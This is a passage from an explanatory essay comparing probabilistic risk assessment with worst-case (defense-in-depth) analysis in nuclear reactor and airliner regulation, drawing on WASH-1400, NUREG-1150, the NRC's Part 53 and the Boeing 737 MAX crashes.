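The core damage frequency for the whole plant is the sum of the frequencies of all the sequences that damage the core. Specialists call this part of the analysis a Level 1 PRA. At Level 2, the analyst estimates how the containment might fail and how much radioactive material would escape. At Level 3, the analyst estimates how much harm the release would do, given the weather and where people live. If the containment fails early in one in ten of the accidents in the example, which occur at a rate of 5.4 in 10 million a year, the frequency of accidents with early containment failure is 5.4 in 100 million a year. If the wind blows toward the nearest town a quarter of the time, such a release would blow toward the town about once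 in 74 million years.

### The *Reactor Safety Study*

The *Reactor Safety Study*, usually known by its document number, WASH-1400, carried these calculations through all three levels. Many people thought this could not be done. Garrick, the engineer who developed the three-question definition of risk with Kaplan, recalls that an AEC task force concluded in 1973 that reactors were too complex for it. By then the AEC had already started the study. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed it, and Saul Levine of the AEC managed the daily work. It employed about 60 people, took three years and cost about $4 million. Congress broke up the AEC before the study was finished, so the NRC published it.

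Rasmussen's team examined Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, the largest plants of their types that were about to start operating. According to an appendix to the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study*, engineers doing conventional safety analysis specified enough redundancy to guarantee a minimum of working safety equipment and did not consider further the possibility that all of it would fail, whereas Rasmussen's team treated every failure as possible and assigned it a probability.

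To find the accidents that mattered, the NRC team reasoned backwards from the harm. A reactor can release a large amount of radioactivity only if its fuel melts, and the fuel melts only if it produces more heat than the cooling removes. Every serious accident, whatever its cause, must therefore involve a failure of either the cooling or the shutdown system. This reasoning answers the charge of incompleteness better than a long list of accidents would, because it also narrows the search for accidents that nobody has thought of. The team acknowledged that it could not prove it had found every way to lose cooling, and it left sabotage out of the numbers because it knew no convincing way to estimate the probability.

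The study estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. Wellock writes that nuclear experts had thought of a meltdown as a one-in-a-million event, so the new figure was 50 times higher. For the 100 reactors that the study projected by about 1980, the chance of a core melt would be one in 200 each year, or about 18 percent over 40 years.

The expected consequences were milder than many people had feared. The most likely result of a core melt was less than one death and less than $1 million of damage outside the plant. To estimate how bad it could get, the team combined different releases, weather conditions and populations in 140,000 ways. These are its results for deaths soon after an accident:

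| Early deaths | Chance per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 3 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100 million |
| About 3,300, the most calculated | 1 in 1 billion |

The largest figure is close to the 3,400 deaths in WASH-740. But the *Reactor Safety Study* also estimated how often an accident would kill that many people, which depended partly on the chance of an unlucky combination of weather and location. According to the study, such conditions could make an accident 100 to 1,000 times worse but were generally rarer by a similar factor.

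The executive summary compared reactors with other dangers and reported that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteor was. These comparisons counted only early deaths. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year, the table showed fewer than ten early deaths. The summary separately estimated that such an accident would cause 170 fatal cancers a year, most of them over a few decades, or several thousand deaths in all. The team said it lacked comparable long-term figures for other kinds of accident, but a reader who saw only the comparisons would have missed most of the deaths. In 1978, a review group appointed by the NRC praised the study's methods but criticized the summary and found that the study had understated its uncertainties.

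The ranking of causes has held up better than the comparisons. The large pipe break, which had dominated worst-case analysis, turned out to contribute little to the risk. Small leaks, transients, human error, common-cause failures and station blackouts (the loss of all alternating-current power) contributed much more. The team estimated that a sudden rupture of the reactor vessel was too unlikely to add much to the total. General Electric had therefore been right to warn in the 1960s about small mishaps.

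The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 combined a small leak with human error. Bartel notes that the *Reactor Safety Study* had not identified this exact sequence, and that Surry's reactor came from a different manufacturer. But the team had named small leaks and human error as leading risks, and had predicted that the containment would limit the harm from most core melts. The accident is better evidence for the claim that regulators had paid too much attention to large pipe breaks than for a frequency of one in 20,000, which one accident cannot confirm.

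The NRC repeated the exercise for five plants, including Surry and Peach Bottom, in *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), usually called NUREG-1150. The analysts had over 15 more years of data from research and operation, and paid much more attention to uncertainty. Where experiments did not settle a question, such as how a containment would behave during a core melt, they asked panels of experts for ranges and included these in the calculation. They also analyzed earthquakes and fires more extensively. According to Bartel, the results were similar to the earlier ones but showed the plants to be somewhat safer.

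NUREG-1150 also showed how much risk can differ between plants. It put a nearby resident's average chance of early death from a reactor accident at about 2 in 100 million a year at Surry and about 5 in 100 billion at Peach Bottom, 400 times lower. The *Reactor Safety Study* had extrapolated from two plants to 100. Estimating the risk from a particular reactor therefore requires a PRA of that reactor.

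### Using the results

Garrick bases the advocates' case largely on such plant studies. He has an interest in it, since he co-founded a consulting firm that carried out about 40 of them. His main claim is that a PRA ranks a plant's weak points, so its owner can fix the worst ones first. He compares this to removing big rocks from a pool, which lowers the water level and exposes other rocks that nobody had noticed.

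The pipe-break example shows how a designer can compare two ways of adding a third pump train. If the new train is identical to the other two and the shared cause disables all three, the chance that every train fails drops by only 7 percent, from 0.001081 to about 0.001001. If it has a different design, shares no cause of failure with the others and also fails once in 100 times, the chance drops a hundredfold. An engineer could have recommended the different design without any numbers, as Clifford Beck of the AEC did when he argued for defenses of different kinds, but the calculation shows how much more that design reduces the chance of failure.

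This comparison also remains reliable when the frequency of pipe breaks is uncertain. If pipes break ten times as often as the analyst thought, all the frequencies rise tenfold and the different design is still far better. A comparison between pipe breaks and earthquakes is less reliable, because an error in either frequency could reverse the ranking. Garrick's colleague Kaplan called probability "the science of handling the lack of data", and advocates argue that a PRA at least shows how uncertain each estimate is. A worst-case analysis usually gives no uncertainty range when it excludes an accident as too unlikely to consider.

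The argument about money had a public test at Indian Point, near New York City, and Zion, near Chicago. In 1979 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, petitioned to shut down two reactors at Indian Point. Regulators also considered requiring both plants to install expensive equipment, including a filtered vent for the containment and a structure to catch a molten core. The owners paid for full PRAs, which Garrick directed. According to the studies, the expensive equipment would reduce the risk very little, and several cheap changes would help more. The plants stayed open without the equipment.

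The first of these conclusions deserves some suspicion because the owners wanted it, especially as it required low estimates for the accidents that the equipment was meant to contain. The cheap changes are more persuasive because they exposed faults in the owners' own plants, and engineers could check them without trusting the final risk figure.

Garrick gives similar examples from unnamed plants. At one, an earthquake could knock two adjoining buildings together and bring down the main control building, while also breaking the insulators on the transformers for outside power. A simple structural change almost eliminated the danger. At another plant, analysts found that one of three diesel generators depended on the other two because of a mistake in the way their fuel pumps started. An analyst has to trace the generators' supporting systems to find this flaw, because three generators look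 like ample redundancy in a plan of the plant.

His most direct challenge to worst-case rules concerns the single-failure criterion. To satisfy it, designers of newer plants separated the safety trains completely, giving each its own power and cooling water. This protects against a fire or flood disabling both. But operators of older plants could connect one train's power supply to another's pump, which is no longer possible in some newer plants.

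Suppose each train needs a pump, a generator, cooling water and ventilation, and each of these fails independently once in 100 times. If the trains are separated, each fails about four times in 100, so both fail about 16 times in 10,000. If operators can swap all four between trains, they lose cooling only when the same one fails in both trains, which happens about 4 times in 10,000. Separation makes losing cooling four times as likely in this example, although both designs satisfy the criterion. The result could reverse at a plant where fires and floods are the main threat, or where operators would have too little time to make the connections. Garrick argues that designers should calculate which arrangement is better for the particular plant.

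Levine used the *Reactor Safety Study* to examine the regulations, and found some too strict and others inadequate. Regulators were sometimes slow to act on findings from such studies. The *Reactor Safety Study* had identified station blackout as an important risk by 1975, but the NRC did not issue a rule requiring plants to cope with one until 1988.

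## The case for using both: how reactors and airliners are regulated

Regulators of reactors and airliners use both methods, arguing that each covers the other's main weakness. A worst-case rule does not depend on analysts' estimates of failure rates, and a PRA can find accidents that are missing from the regulator's list. The NRC Office of the Inspector General adds that PRA can include equipment a worst-case analysis ignores, such as an ordinary pump that was not built to nuclear safety standards but would probably work in an emergency.

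The case for using both methods assumes that they are prone to different errors. If both rely on the same wrong assumption, the second adds little protection, just as a backup pump adds little if it has the same design flaw as the first.

### Structuralists and rationalists

In May 1999 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which independently advises the NRC, complained to the agency's chairman about "seemingly arbitrary appeals to defense in depth". Its letter, *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999), gave four examples of such appeals delaying changes that risk analysis seemed to support. Two concerned new limits on leaks from steam generator tubes and rules for digital control systems. An attached paper by Sorensen, Apostolakis, Kress and Powers traced the problem to two views of what defense in depth is for.

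For each barrier, structuralists ask what would happen if it failed, and then require another. A reactor must therefore have a containment and an emergency plan, however unlikely it is to need them. Structuralists see PRA as a way to measure how well the barriers work. EPRI (2020), the electricity industry's research institute, summarizes this attitude on a slide as "regardless of low risk, meet requirements".

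Rationalists begin with numerical limits on risk. They use PRA to check that a plant meets the limits, estimate how uncertain the result is, and add barriers where the uncertainty is greatest. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards acknowledged that on this view a reactor could conceivably meet its limit on large releases without a containment.

Fire protection is an example of how a rationalist would use extra barriers. A fire is especially dangerous where the cables of two redundant systems run close together. To estimate how often a large fire will start near such cables, analysts multiply the recorded rate of fires by two guesses, the share of fires that grow large and the share of those that start near the cables. Suppose a plant has one fire every ten years and both guesses are one in 100. The estimated chance is then one in 100,000 a year, but if both guesses are ten times too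 low, the actual chance is one in 1,000 a year. Because the calculation was so weak, the committee thought regulators should require strict fire prevention and regular inspections in those places. It also wanted barriers against smoke, which the fire models of the time left out.

Sorensen and his colleagues saw advantages in both views. The structuralist approach had served the industry well, but it had also imposed unnecessary costs and missed some important accidents. In one such accident, the valves between a reactor's high-pressure cooling system and a low-pressure pipe fail, and the pipe bursts. If it breaks outside the containment, the water escapes and the containment cannot hold the radioactive material in. Analysts recognized this danger only after they had PRA.

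A regulator cannot determine from either view when there are enough barriers. The committee proposed limiting the uncertainty as well as the risk. A plant would have to meet one limit on its core damage frequency, another on the frequency of large early releases, and a third on how uncertain the release estimate was. If the uncertainty was too great, the owner would need a better containment or a lower estimated risk. But analysts who overlook a whole type of accident will also understate the uncertainty. The committee knew this and said experts would have to use judgment to allow for what the PRA could not measure.

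Sorensen and his colleagues proposed a compromise in which regulators would be structuralists about the plant as a whole and rationalists about its details. Every plant would need a balance between preventing core damage and containing it, but engineers would add barriers to individual systems only where the PRA was weak. They expected the rationalist view to provide the better foundation eventually, once PRA could model most of what mattered. Nourbakhsh reports in *Dealing with Beyond-Design-Basis Accidents in Nuclear Safety Decisions* that the task force the NRC set up after the 2011 Fukushima accident wanted defense in depth to remain the main organizing principle, with PRA in support.

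### From safety goals to a change at one plant

In 1986 the NRC adopted numerical safety goals under which a reactor should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risks its neighbors already face. An American's chance of dying in an accident was then about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the limit for early death in a reactor accident is 5 in 10 million a year for the average person living within a mile of the plant. A similar goal covers cancer deaths within ten miles. NUREG-1150 estimated the risk of early death at Surry at about 2 in 100 million, one twenty-fifth of the limit.

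These goals limit the risk to each neighbor but not the number of neighbors, so a plant near a city can meet them and still put many more people at risk than a remote one. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards also wanted limits on total deaths and contaminated land. The goals guide the NRC's own decisions, and a plant that misses one does not break the law. The staff rarely calculate deaths and instead use two substitutes, a core damage frequency of one in 10,000 per reactor-year and a large early release frequency of one in 100,000.

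In its 1995 policy statement on PRA, the NRC committed to using the method more in all its regulatory work, but to complement worst-case analysis and support defense in depth. Sorensen and his colleagues concluded that this gave PRA the subordinate role.

Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC issued in 1998, turned the policy into a procedure for owners who want to change the terms of a plant's license. The change must comply with the regulations, unless the owner is openly asking for an exemption, and it must preserve defense in depth and adequate safety margins. The owner must also monitor the results. Finally, any increase in risk must be small, and the guide gives these limits:

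| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | Usual NRC response |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1 million | Acceptable |
| Between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 100,000 | Acceptable if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Not acceptable |

The limits for large early releases are ten times stricter.

Suppose that a plant has two emergency diesel generators and may run for only three days with one of them out of service. The owner wants 14 days, so that mechanics can overhaul a generator without shutting down the reactor. According to the plant's PRA, the core damage frequency is 3 in 100,000 a year with both generators available and 12 in 100,000 with one missing. If the change means 14 extra days a year with one generator missing, the increase is

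$$(0.00012 - 0.00003) \times \frac{14}{365} \approx 0.0000035$$

or 3.5 in a million. That falls in the middle row of the table, and the plant's total is still well below one in 10,000. If one in 20 of the additional accidents caused a large early release, the increase in that frequency would be about 1.7 in 10 million. This also falls in the middle range, so the owner passes the numerical test as long as the plant's total for such releases is below one in 100,000.

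But the owner still has to preserve defense in depth. If the grid fails while one generator is under maintenance, the plant depends entirely on the other. The NRC's 2012 guidance for its reviewers therefore calls for a supplementary power source, such as an extra generator, while the first is out of service, and normally limits that period to 14 days. The owner may have to provide the extra source even if the calculated increase in risk is acceptable without it.

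Ten changes like this one would more than double the plant's core damage frequency, to about 6.5 in 100,000, even though each would pass on its own. Under the guide, owners and reviewers should therefore consider the combined effect of past changes.

### Part 53

On 25 March 2026 the NRC affirmed Part 53, a new set of licensing rules that companies can use instead of the older ones. It took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. The older rules suit large water-cooled reactors, and many of their requirements make little sense for a reactor cooled by gas or molten salt. Part 53 is meant to cover any technology, so companies propose many of their own risk measures and targets. Campbell (2026), in the law firm commentary *Navigating Nuclear*, says that PRA was largely complementary under the older rules but is now central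 to classifying safety equipment and planning for emergencies and security.

However, the rule itself, *Design and Analysis Requirements* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), allows a company to use "other systematic risk evaluations" instead of a PRA. Either way, the company must use the results to help select the accidents it will analyze and to help classify equipment, and must update the analysis at least every five years.

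The highest class of equipment still depends on worst-case analysis. The eCFR's *General Provisions* defines equipment as "safety-related" if the company relies on it to meet the radiation limits for design-basis accidents. A middle class covers other equipment that matters to risk or defense in depth. A backup pump might belong there if the design-basis analysis does not rely on it but the PRA shows it prevents many accidents. Everything else needs no special treatment.

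Every applicant must conservatively analyze at least one design-basis accident, assuming that only safety-related equipment is available to respond. According to subpart B of the rule, as republished by CustomsMobile, a person at the edge of the site must not receive more than 25 rem of radiation in any two-hour period after the release begins. That is about 80 times what an average American receives from natural sources in a year. The NRC uses this figure to test designs and does not consider it an acceptable dose in an emergency.

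Subpart B also keeps a structuralist rule for accidents outside the design basis. A company may not rely on a single piece of equipment, human action or procedure to deal with all such accidents, "no matter how robust" it is. But neither this rule nor the section on accident analysis mentions the single-failure criterion.

Some supporters of nuclear power wanted a larger change. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* argues that the ban on relying on a single feature can make an inherently safe design more complex without much effect on its risk. The think tank also warns that letting companies choose their own risk analysis leaves them unsure how the NRC will judge it. The first complaint is right if the design is as safe as its developer believes. But new types of reactor have little operating history, so that belief is least tested for the designs the rule would burden most.

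No company appears to have filed a full application under Part 53 yet. AMPERA, a startup developing a small thorium-fueled reactor, has linked its plans to the rule, but Tomorrow's World Today's *Nuclear Startup Seeks Licensing For its Thorium-Fueled Reactors* (2026) describes only early contact with the NRC. First American Nuclear (2026) is developing a reactor cooled by lead and bismuth, the kind of unusual design Part 53 should help, but it chose the existing rules and advertised the choice as a way to reduce regulatory risk. The existing rules may change too. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reported a 553-page proposal in July, part of a wider US campaign against conservatism in nuclear regulation.

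### One in a billion

Airliner designers also have to satisfy both kinds of requirement. They begin by listing failure conditions, which are the ways a system could endanger the flight, such as the loss of all hydraulic power. They then assign each one to a class according to how bad its effects would be, and the class determines how often it may happen:

| Class | Typical effect | Highest allowed frequency, per flight hour |
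|---|---|---|
| Major | Much more work for the crew, or a significant loss of safety margin | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | The crew may be unable to do its job properly, or a few people may die | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The last limit came from accident records and a guess. Regulators found about one serious accident per million flight hours, and attributed about a tenth of them to failures of aircraft systems. They then assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the risk equally among them:

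$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

An airliner with 1,000 such conditions could therefore meet every individual limit and still have ten times the intended total risk. Nobody can check the limit by flying, either, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to reach a billion hours. Designers instead calculate the frequency from the failure rates of the parts, using fault trees like those in a reactor PRA. They do not assign a failure rate to software. The class of the failure determines how thoroughly they must review and test the code.

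A worst-case rule covers the possibility that these calculations are wrong. No single failure may cause a catastrophic failure condition, whatever its estimated probability. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote this explicitly into its main rule on system safety in 2024, after applying it for decades through guidance.

A design can meet either requirement and still fail the other. If a jammed valve would bring down the aircraft, the design is unacceptable even if the valve is calculated to jam only once in ten billion hours, a tenth of the permitted rate. If instead either of two independent computers can control the aircraft, and each fails once in 10,000 hours, no single failure is catastrophic. But both computers will fail on about one in 100 million one-hour flights, which is ten times the permitted rate.

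Other aviation rules leave out probability. The designer of a twin-engine airliner must assume that an engine fails during take-off, when the aircraft is going too fast to stop on the runway. Once its wheels are up, the aircraft must still be able to climb at a gradient of at least 2.4 percent, or 24 meters for every kilometer it travels. The designer does not have to show that it can climb after losing both engines. In 2009, birds disabled both engines of an Airbus A320 shortly after it left New York, and the pilots landed it on the Hudson River.

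### The Boeing 737 MAX

The limit on risk and the ban on single failures both depend on the severity class. If designers put a failure in too mild a class, they can relax both protections, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward. In some steep maneuvers the engines made the nose too easy to raise, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. At first the software could move the tail at most 0.6 degrees. During development Boeing extended it to lower speeds and allowed up to 2.5 degrees at a time. The software could also activate again after the pilots corrected it. It relied on one sensor to measure the aircraft's angle to the airflow, although the aircraft had two.

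Boeing classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major". It assumed that pilots would notice the movement within seconds, counter it with the normal controls and, if necessary, switch off the motor that moved the tail. On that assumption the failure was not catastrophic, so the ban on single failures did not apply and the system could rely on one sensor.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered the software on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after another false sensor reading, killing all 157 aboard.

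Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, in its 2019 report on the Lion Air crash, found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were wrong but consistent with the industry's guidelines. Those assumptions had allowed a design that relied on one sensor to meet the certification requirements. The US National Transportation Safety Board, in a 2019 report on the same assumptions, found that the simulator tests had misled Boeing because they showed how pilots reacted when the tail moved by itself, but did not simulate the sensor failure that would cause it. In the real flights, the false reading also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with warnings about speed and altitude.

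The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely. Indonesian investigators reported that a third pilot, who happened to be traveling in the cockpit, had helped them. In all, three crews faced the failure in service, and two lost control. Three cases are too few to establish a rate, but they are hard to reconcile with a design that relied on pilots to respond correctly.

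A simple calculation would have shown how much depended on the crews. If the sensor failed once in 100,000 flight hours, the highest rate allowed for a major failure, crews could lose control in no more than one in 10,000 of those failures without exceeding the catastrophic limit. If one crew in 100 lost control, crashes would be 100 times more frequent than that limit allows. A PRA with a branch for the pilots' response would have exposed the assumption, although someone would still have had to choose a realistic figure. A simpler worst-case rule, that designers must assume the crew does not respond, would have ruled out relying on one sensor.

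Regulators could not easily challenge the classification. The *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019), an examination of the certification that the FAA requested from a group of American and foreign aviation authorities, found that Boeing's documents described the software piecemeal and that the FAA did not fully know what the software did.

The FAA also made a probabilistic estimate after the first crash. In a 2020 report, investigators for the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described a December 2018 FAA analysis that projected about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. If 4,800 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, 15 crashes would amount to one every 29 million hours, a rate about 35 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix,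 and relied on a notice reminding pilots how to respond. Regulators accept more risk for short periods than they would in a new design, because grounding a fleet is costly. But the notice relied on pilots in much the same way as the original classification had, and the second crash came about three months after the analysis.

Boeing's revised software compares the readings from both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once for each event, and pilots can overcome it with the control column. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020.

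### When the methods disagree

An airliner design must meet both the worst-case and the probabilistic requirements to be certified, so the stricter one sets the limit. Reactor regulation is less consistent, and the outcome often depends on who is asking for a change.

If a PRA suggests that an existing requirement contributes little to safety, the requirement usually stays. Sorensen and his colleagues observed that regulators responded less aggressively to such findings than to apparent safety deficiencies. Nourbakhsh notes that when the NRC revised its reactor rules to focus on the largest risks, it made the revisions voluntary, so owners could keep following the old requirements. This caution is reasonable because a mistaken decision to remove a barrier may stay hidden until an accident, while the cost of keeping the barrier appears in every year's budget.

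The burden of proof is reversed when the NRC considers adding a barrier. The law requires "adequate protection" of the public, which the agency must enforce regardless of cost. For anything beyond that, it can weigh costs against benefits, and it uses PRA to estimate the benefits. In 2012 its staff recommended filtered vents for 31 US reactors with containments similar to those at Fukushima. The vents would release pressure during a core melt while trapping most of the radioactive material. The staff acknowledged that the calculated benefits did not justify the cost, but made the structuralist argument that defense in depth did. This time the commissioners followed the calculation. In 2013 they ordered stronger vents without requiring filters, and in 2015 they abandoned work on a rule that might have required them.

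These cases show that someone has to decide in advance which method takes precedence when the two conflict, but not that the methods are incompatible. The diesel generator guidance makes that choice fairly well, because the owner gets the longer repair time that the PRA supports and provides another source of power in case the PRA is wrong.

Part 53 should produce fewer disagreements, since companies use their risk analysis to help choose the design-basis accidents. Nourbakhsh describes the older system's lack of coherence as an obstacle to progress, partly because the two methods did not consider the same accidents. But the separation also protected against omissions in the risk analysis. Regulators had drawn up much of the older list before any reactor had a full PRA, so a company whose analysts overlooked a large pipe break would still have had to design for one. Under Part 53, an accident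 missing from the risk analysis could also be missing from the design-basis list. The NRC's reviewers might notice the omission, or the other engineering methods the company must use might reveal it. If not, the plant's best protection will be barriers that work whatever caused the accident.

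## Is the choice of worst case subjective and too costly?

A company that has to pay for barriers against an accident that will probably never happen may reasonably ask who chose that accident. Critics of worst-case analysis say that the list of accidents depends on who draws it up, that pessimistic assumptions multiply until the result is absurd, and that the resulting requirements can cost more than they are worth or even reduce safety. A critic can be right about one of these and wrong about the others. For example, a regulator might choose a sensible accident but then overestimate the radiation dose from it a thousandfold.

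### Who decides what is credible

*A New Treatment of Low Probability Events* (Critchley, 1984), a London doctoral thesis on reactor accidents, defines "credible" but adds that the definition has "many variants". In its version, nuclear engineers call a sequence of events credible if it could run to completion, however unlikely that is. An incredible failure would need mechanisms that nobody could reasonably believe in. Other engineers judge credibility by frequency. British regulators normally leave a fault inside the plant out of the design basis if it would start less than about once in 100,000 years.

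These two tests can give opposite results. A reactor vessel could burst, so a burst is credible by Critchley's definition, but most estimates put its frequency well below the British cut-off. A numerical cut-off is less objective than it looks, because somebody still has to estimate the frequency.

An analyst can also change the answer by grouping accidents differently. The Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide by representatives of Britain's nuclear operators, describes 10,000 consignments of radioactive waste. The most radioactive had almost 100 times the average activity and more than eight times that of the 99th percentile. In the guide's example, an accident with waste at the 99th percentile gives a worker 1.9 rem, just under the 2 rem at which full worst-case analysis begins. The most radioactive consignment would give 16 rem.

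The guide suggests treating the top 1 percent of consignments as a separate accident. If an accident happens to a consignment once in 5,000 years, it happens to one from the top 1 percent only once in 500,000 years. That frequency is below the British cut-off, so the analyst can drop the worst version from the design basis even though the waste is the same. The guide recommends extra protection for those consignments where it is practicable, and a PRA would still count them. But a company that relied on the cut-off alone could remove almost any severe accident by defining it narrowly enough. Farmer was therefore right that the line between credible and incredible accidents is arbitrary, and a numerical line does not fully answer his objection.

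Defenders of worst-case analysis reply that a regulator can at least choose the worst case in public. The American rule on the large pipe break leaves the analyst little room to choose a milder accident, and anyone who considers the rule foolish can say so. PRA involves at least as much judgment, but fewer people will examine it. The Safety Case Forum describes an author who knew that a facility had had two fires in ten years, argued that new precautions would prevent any more, and entered a frequency of one in 10,000 years, which is 2,000 times lower than the facility's recorded rate. Separate PRA teams can also disagree widely about the same plant.

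This reply works best when the regulator chooses the accident and applies it to every company. It is weaker when each company proposes its own list, as under Part 53, and it fails if the rules only tell people to imagine the worst.

### The worst-case rule in environmental law

The United States tried such a rule between 1978 and 1986. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the effects of major projects before going ahead. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversaw the process, required agencies to publish a worst-case analysis when they lacked important information that they could not obtain at a reasonable cost or that nobody knew how to obtain. They also had to indicate how probable the worst case was.

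Courts enforced this strictly. In 1983 a federal appeals court required the Army Corps of Engineers to consider a supertanker losing its entire cargo before allowing an oil terminal at Galveston, Texas. The same year another appeals court required a worst-case analysis of herbicide spraying in Oregon because scientists did not know whether the chemicals could cause cancer. The agency had considered the risk too small to need such an analysis.

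The rule had no list of accidents to analyze and no limit on what an analyst could add to a scenario. An analyst who started with the oil spill could add a storm and then a failure of the clean-up equipment. In 1986 the council withdrew the requirement, complaining that it could lead to "endless hypothesis and speculation" and took up agencies' time without helping them make decisions.

Under the replacement rule, an agency had to state what information was missing and why it mattered, summarize the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the foreseeable effects using generally accepted scientific methods. Agencies still had to consider unlikely catastrophes if the analysis rested on credible evidence rather than pure conjecture. The council thus applied the word "credible" to the evidence for an accident, which an outsider can examine more easily than someone's judgment of what might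 happen.

The Supreme Court considered the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The Forest Service wanted to permit a ski resort in Washington State. It expected the resort to reduce a mule deer herd by about 15 percent, but state officials feared it could halve the herd. An appeals court had ordered a worst-case analysis because the effects were uncertain. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the act itself had never required one and that the council had good reasons for changing its rule. In 2025, the council rescinded all its regulations under the act, including the 1986 replacement.

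This history is stronger evidence against open-ended worst cases than against design-basis accidents. The act requires an agency to study harm but not to prevent it, so the Forest Service could have described the loss of every deer and then approved the resort. A reactor designer is given a specific accident and a numerical limit, and must change the design if the accident would exceed that limit. The 1978 rule specified neither an accident nor a limit, so agencies and their opponents could argue indefinitely about whether the case analyzed was severe enough.

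### How pessimistic assumptions multiply

Even after everyone has agreed on the accident, the analyst still has to choose the numbers. To estimate the dose from an airborne release, for instance, the analyst multiplies the amount of radioactive material by the share that escapes and by the share that gets past the filters. The Safety Case Forum supposes that each of these three inputs is ten times worse than the best estimate. The calculated dose is then

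$$10 \times 10 \times 10 = 1{,}000$$

times the best estimate, which most specialists would consider excessive, although each assumption may have looked reasonable on its own.

The same thing happens when the analyst chooses each value by a statistical rule. Suppose there are $n$ independent inputs, each with a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Let all the logarithms have the same standard deviation, $\sigma$. The analyst sets every input at its 95th percentile, which is $1.645\sigma$ above the median on the logarithmic scale. Multiplying the inputs means adding their logarithms, so the result is $1.645n\sigma$ above the median. But the standard deviation of the sum is only $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, because high values of some inputs tend to coincide with low values of others. Measured in standard deviations, the result is therefore

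$$z = \frac{1.645\,n\sigma}{\sigma\sqrt{n}} = 1.645\sqrt{n}$$

above the median. The bell curve then gives the chance that the true value is even higher:

| Inputs set at their 95th percentile | Standard deviations above the median | Chance that the true value is higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 2.85 | 1 in 460 |
| 5 | 3.68 | 1 in 8,500 |
| 10 | 5.20 | 1 in 10 million |

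With three inputs, the result is already near the 99.8th percentile. With ten, an analyst may believe that the chance of a higher value is about 5 percent, when it is actually one in ten million.

The size of the error depends on how uncertain the inputs are. If each input's 95th percentile is ten times its median, combining three of these percentiles gives a dose 1,000 times the median. The true 95th percentile of the dose is only $10^{\sqrt{3}}$, or about 54, times the median, so the analyst has overstated it by a factor of almost 19.

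The guide recommends setting only two inputs at about their 95th percentile and using the mean for the others. With ten inputs, each with a 95th percentile three times its median, this puts the result near the 97th percentile, close to what the analyst probably wanted. Best estimate plus uncertainty avoids the problem more directly, because it applies the 95 percent only to the final result.

Large overestimates do occur in practice. The guide describes a British company that routinely calculates both a worst-case dose and a best estimate. For radioactive material that people breathe in or swallow, the two differed by a factor of about 200. When the company reviewed its best estimate, it found so many pessimistic assumptions that it judged the estimate conservative enough on its own.

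But the arithmetic in the table holds only if the inputs are independent. A hot fire might release more material and also damage the filters, in which case high values would tend to occur together. If three inputs each have a correlation of 0.5 with the others, the chance that the true value exceeds the analyst's result is about one in 46, ten times higher than if they were independent. If they always rise and fall together, the chance is one in 20, and the analyst has not been too cautious. An engineer therefore has to know how the inputs are related to decide how much pessimism to remove, and there may be little evidence about that for a new type of plant.

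Defenders also argue that excess pessimism protects against problems nobody knows about yet. In 1973 the AEC apparently did not realize how much hydrogen would weaken fuel cladding, and the pessimistic calculations gave reactors some protection while researchers found out. Reactors would have lost that protection if analysts had removed every known exaggeration.

This is a good reason to keep a margin, as long as engineers know how large it is. A dose calculation that is 1,000 times too high gives no protection against a tsunami, and the Safety Case Forum warns that a tsunami only slightly higher than the sea wall could be catastrophic. The Forum also describes companies that answer one unexpected problem after another by pointing to the same conservative assumption, until they have used up the margin without noticing. An engineer who calculates a realistic value and then adds a stated margin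 can keep track of how much is left.

### When caution does harm

The Safety Case Forum claims that too much conservatism can be "the enemy of safety". In one of its examples, analysts overestimated the radiation from nuclear fuel on a ramp, and their company installed a radiation-triggered lock to keep people out whenever fuel was present. When staff tested it with real fuel, the radiation was too weak to trigger the lock, and the door still opened. The company had wasted its money, and workers who see such a failure may take the next precaution less seriously.

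In another example, designing for the worst case created a new hazard. Designers gave a tank of self-heating radioactive liquid four cooling coils, enough for the hottest liquid they expected. The coils cooled the actual liquid too much, so the operators took two out of use. A later review found that a disused coil could leak and fill with radioactive liquid, which would flow out past the shielding when the coil was put back into service. The operators withdrew the instruction for reusing the coils before anyone received an unusual dose.

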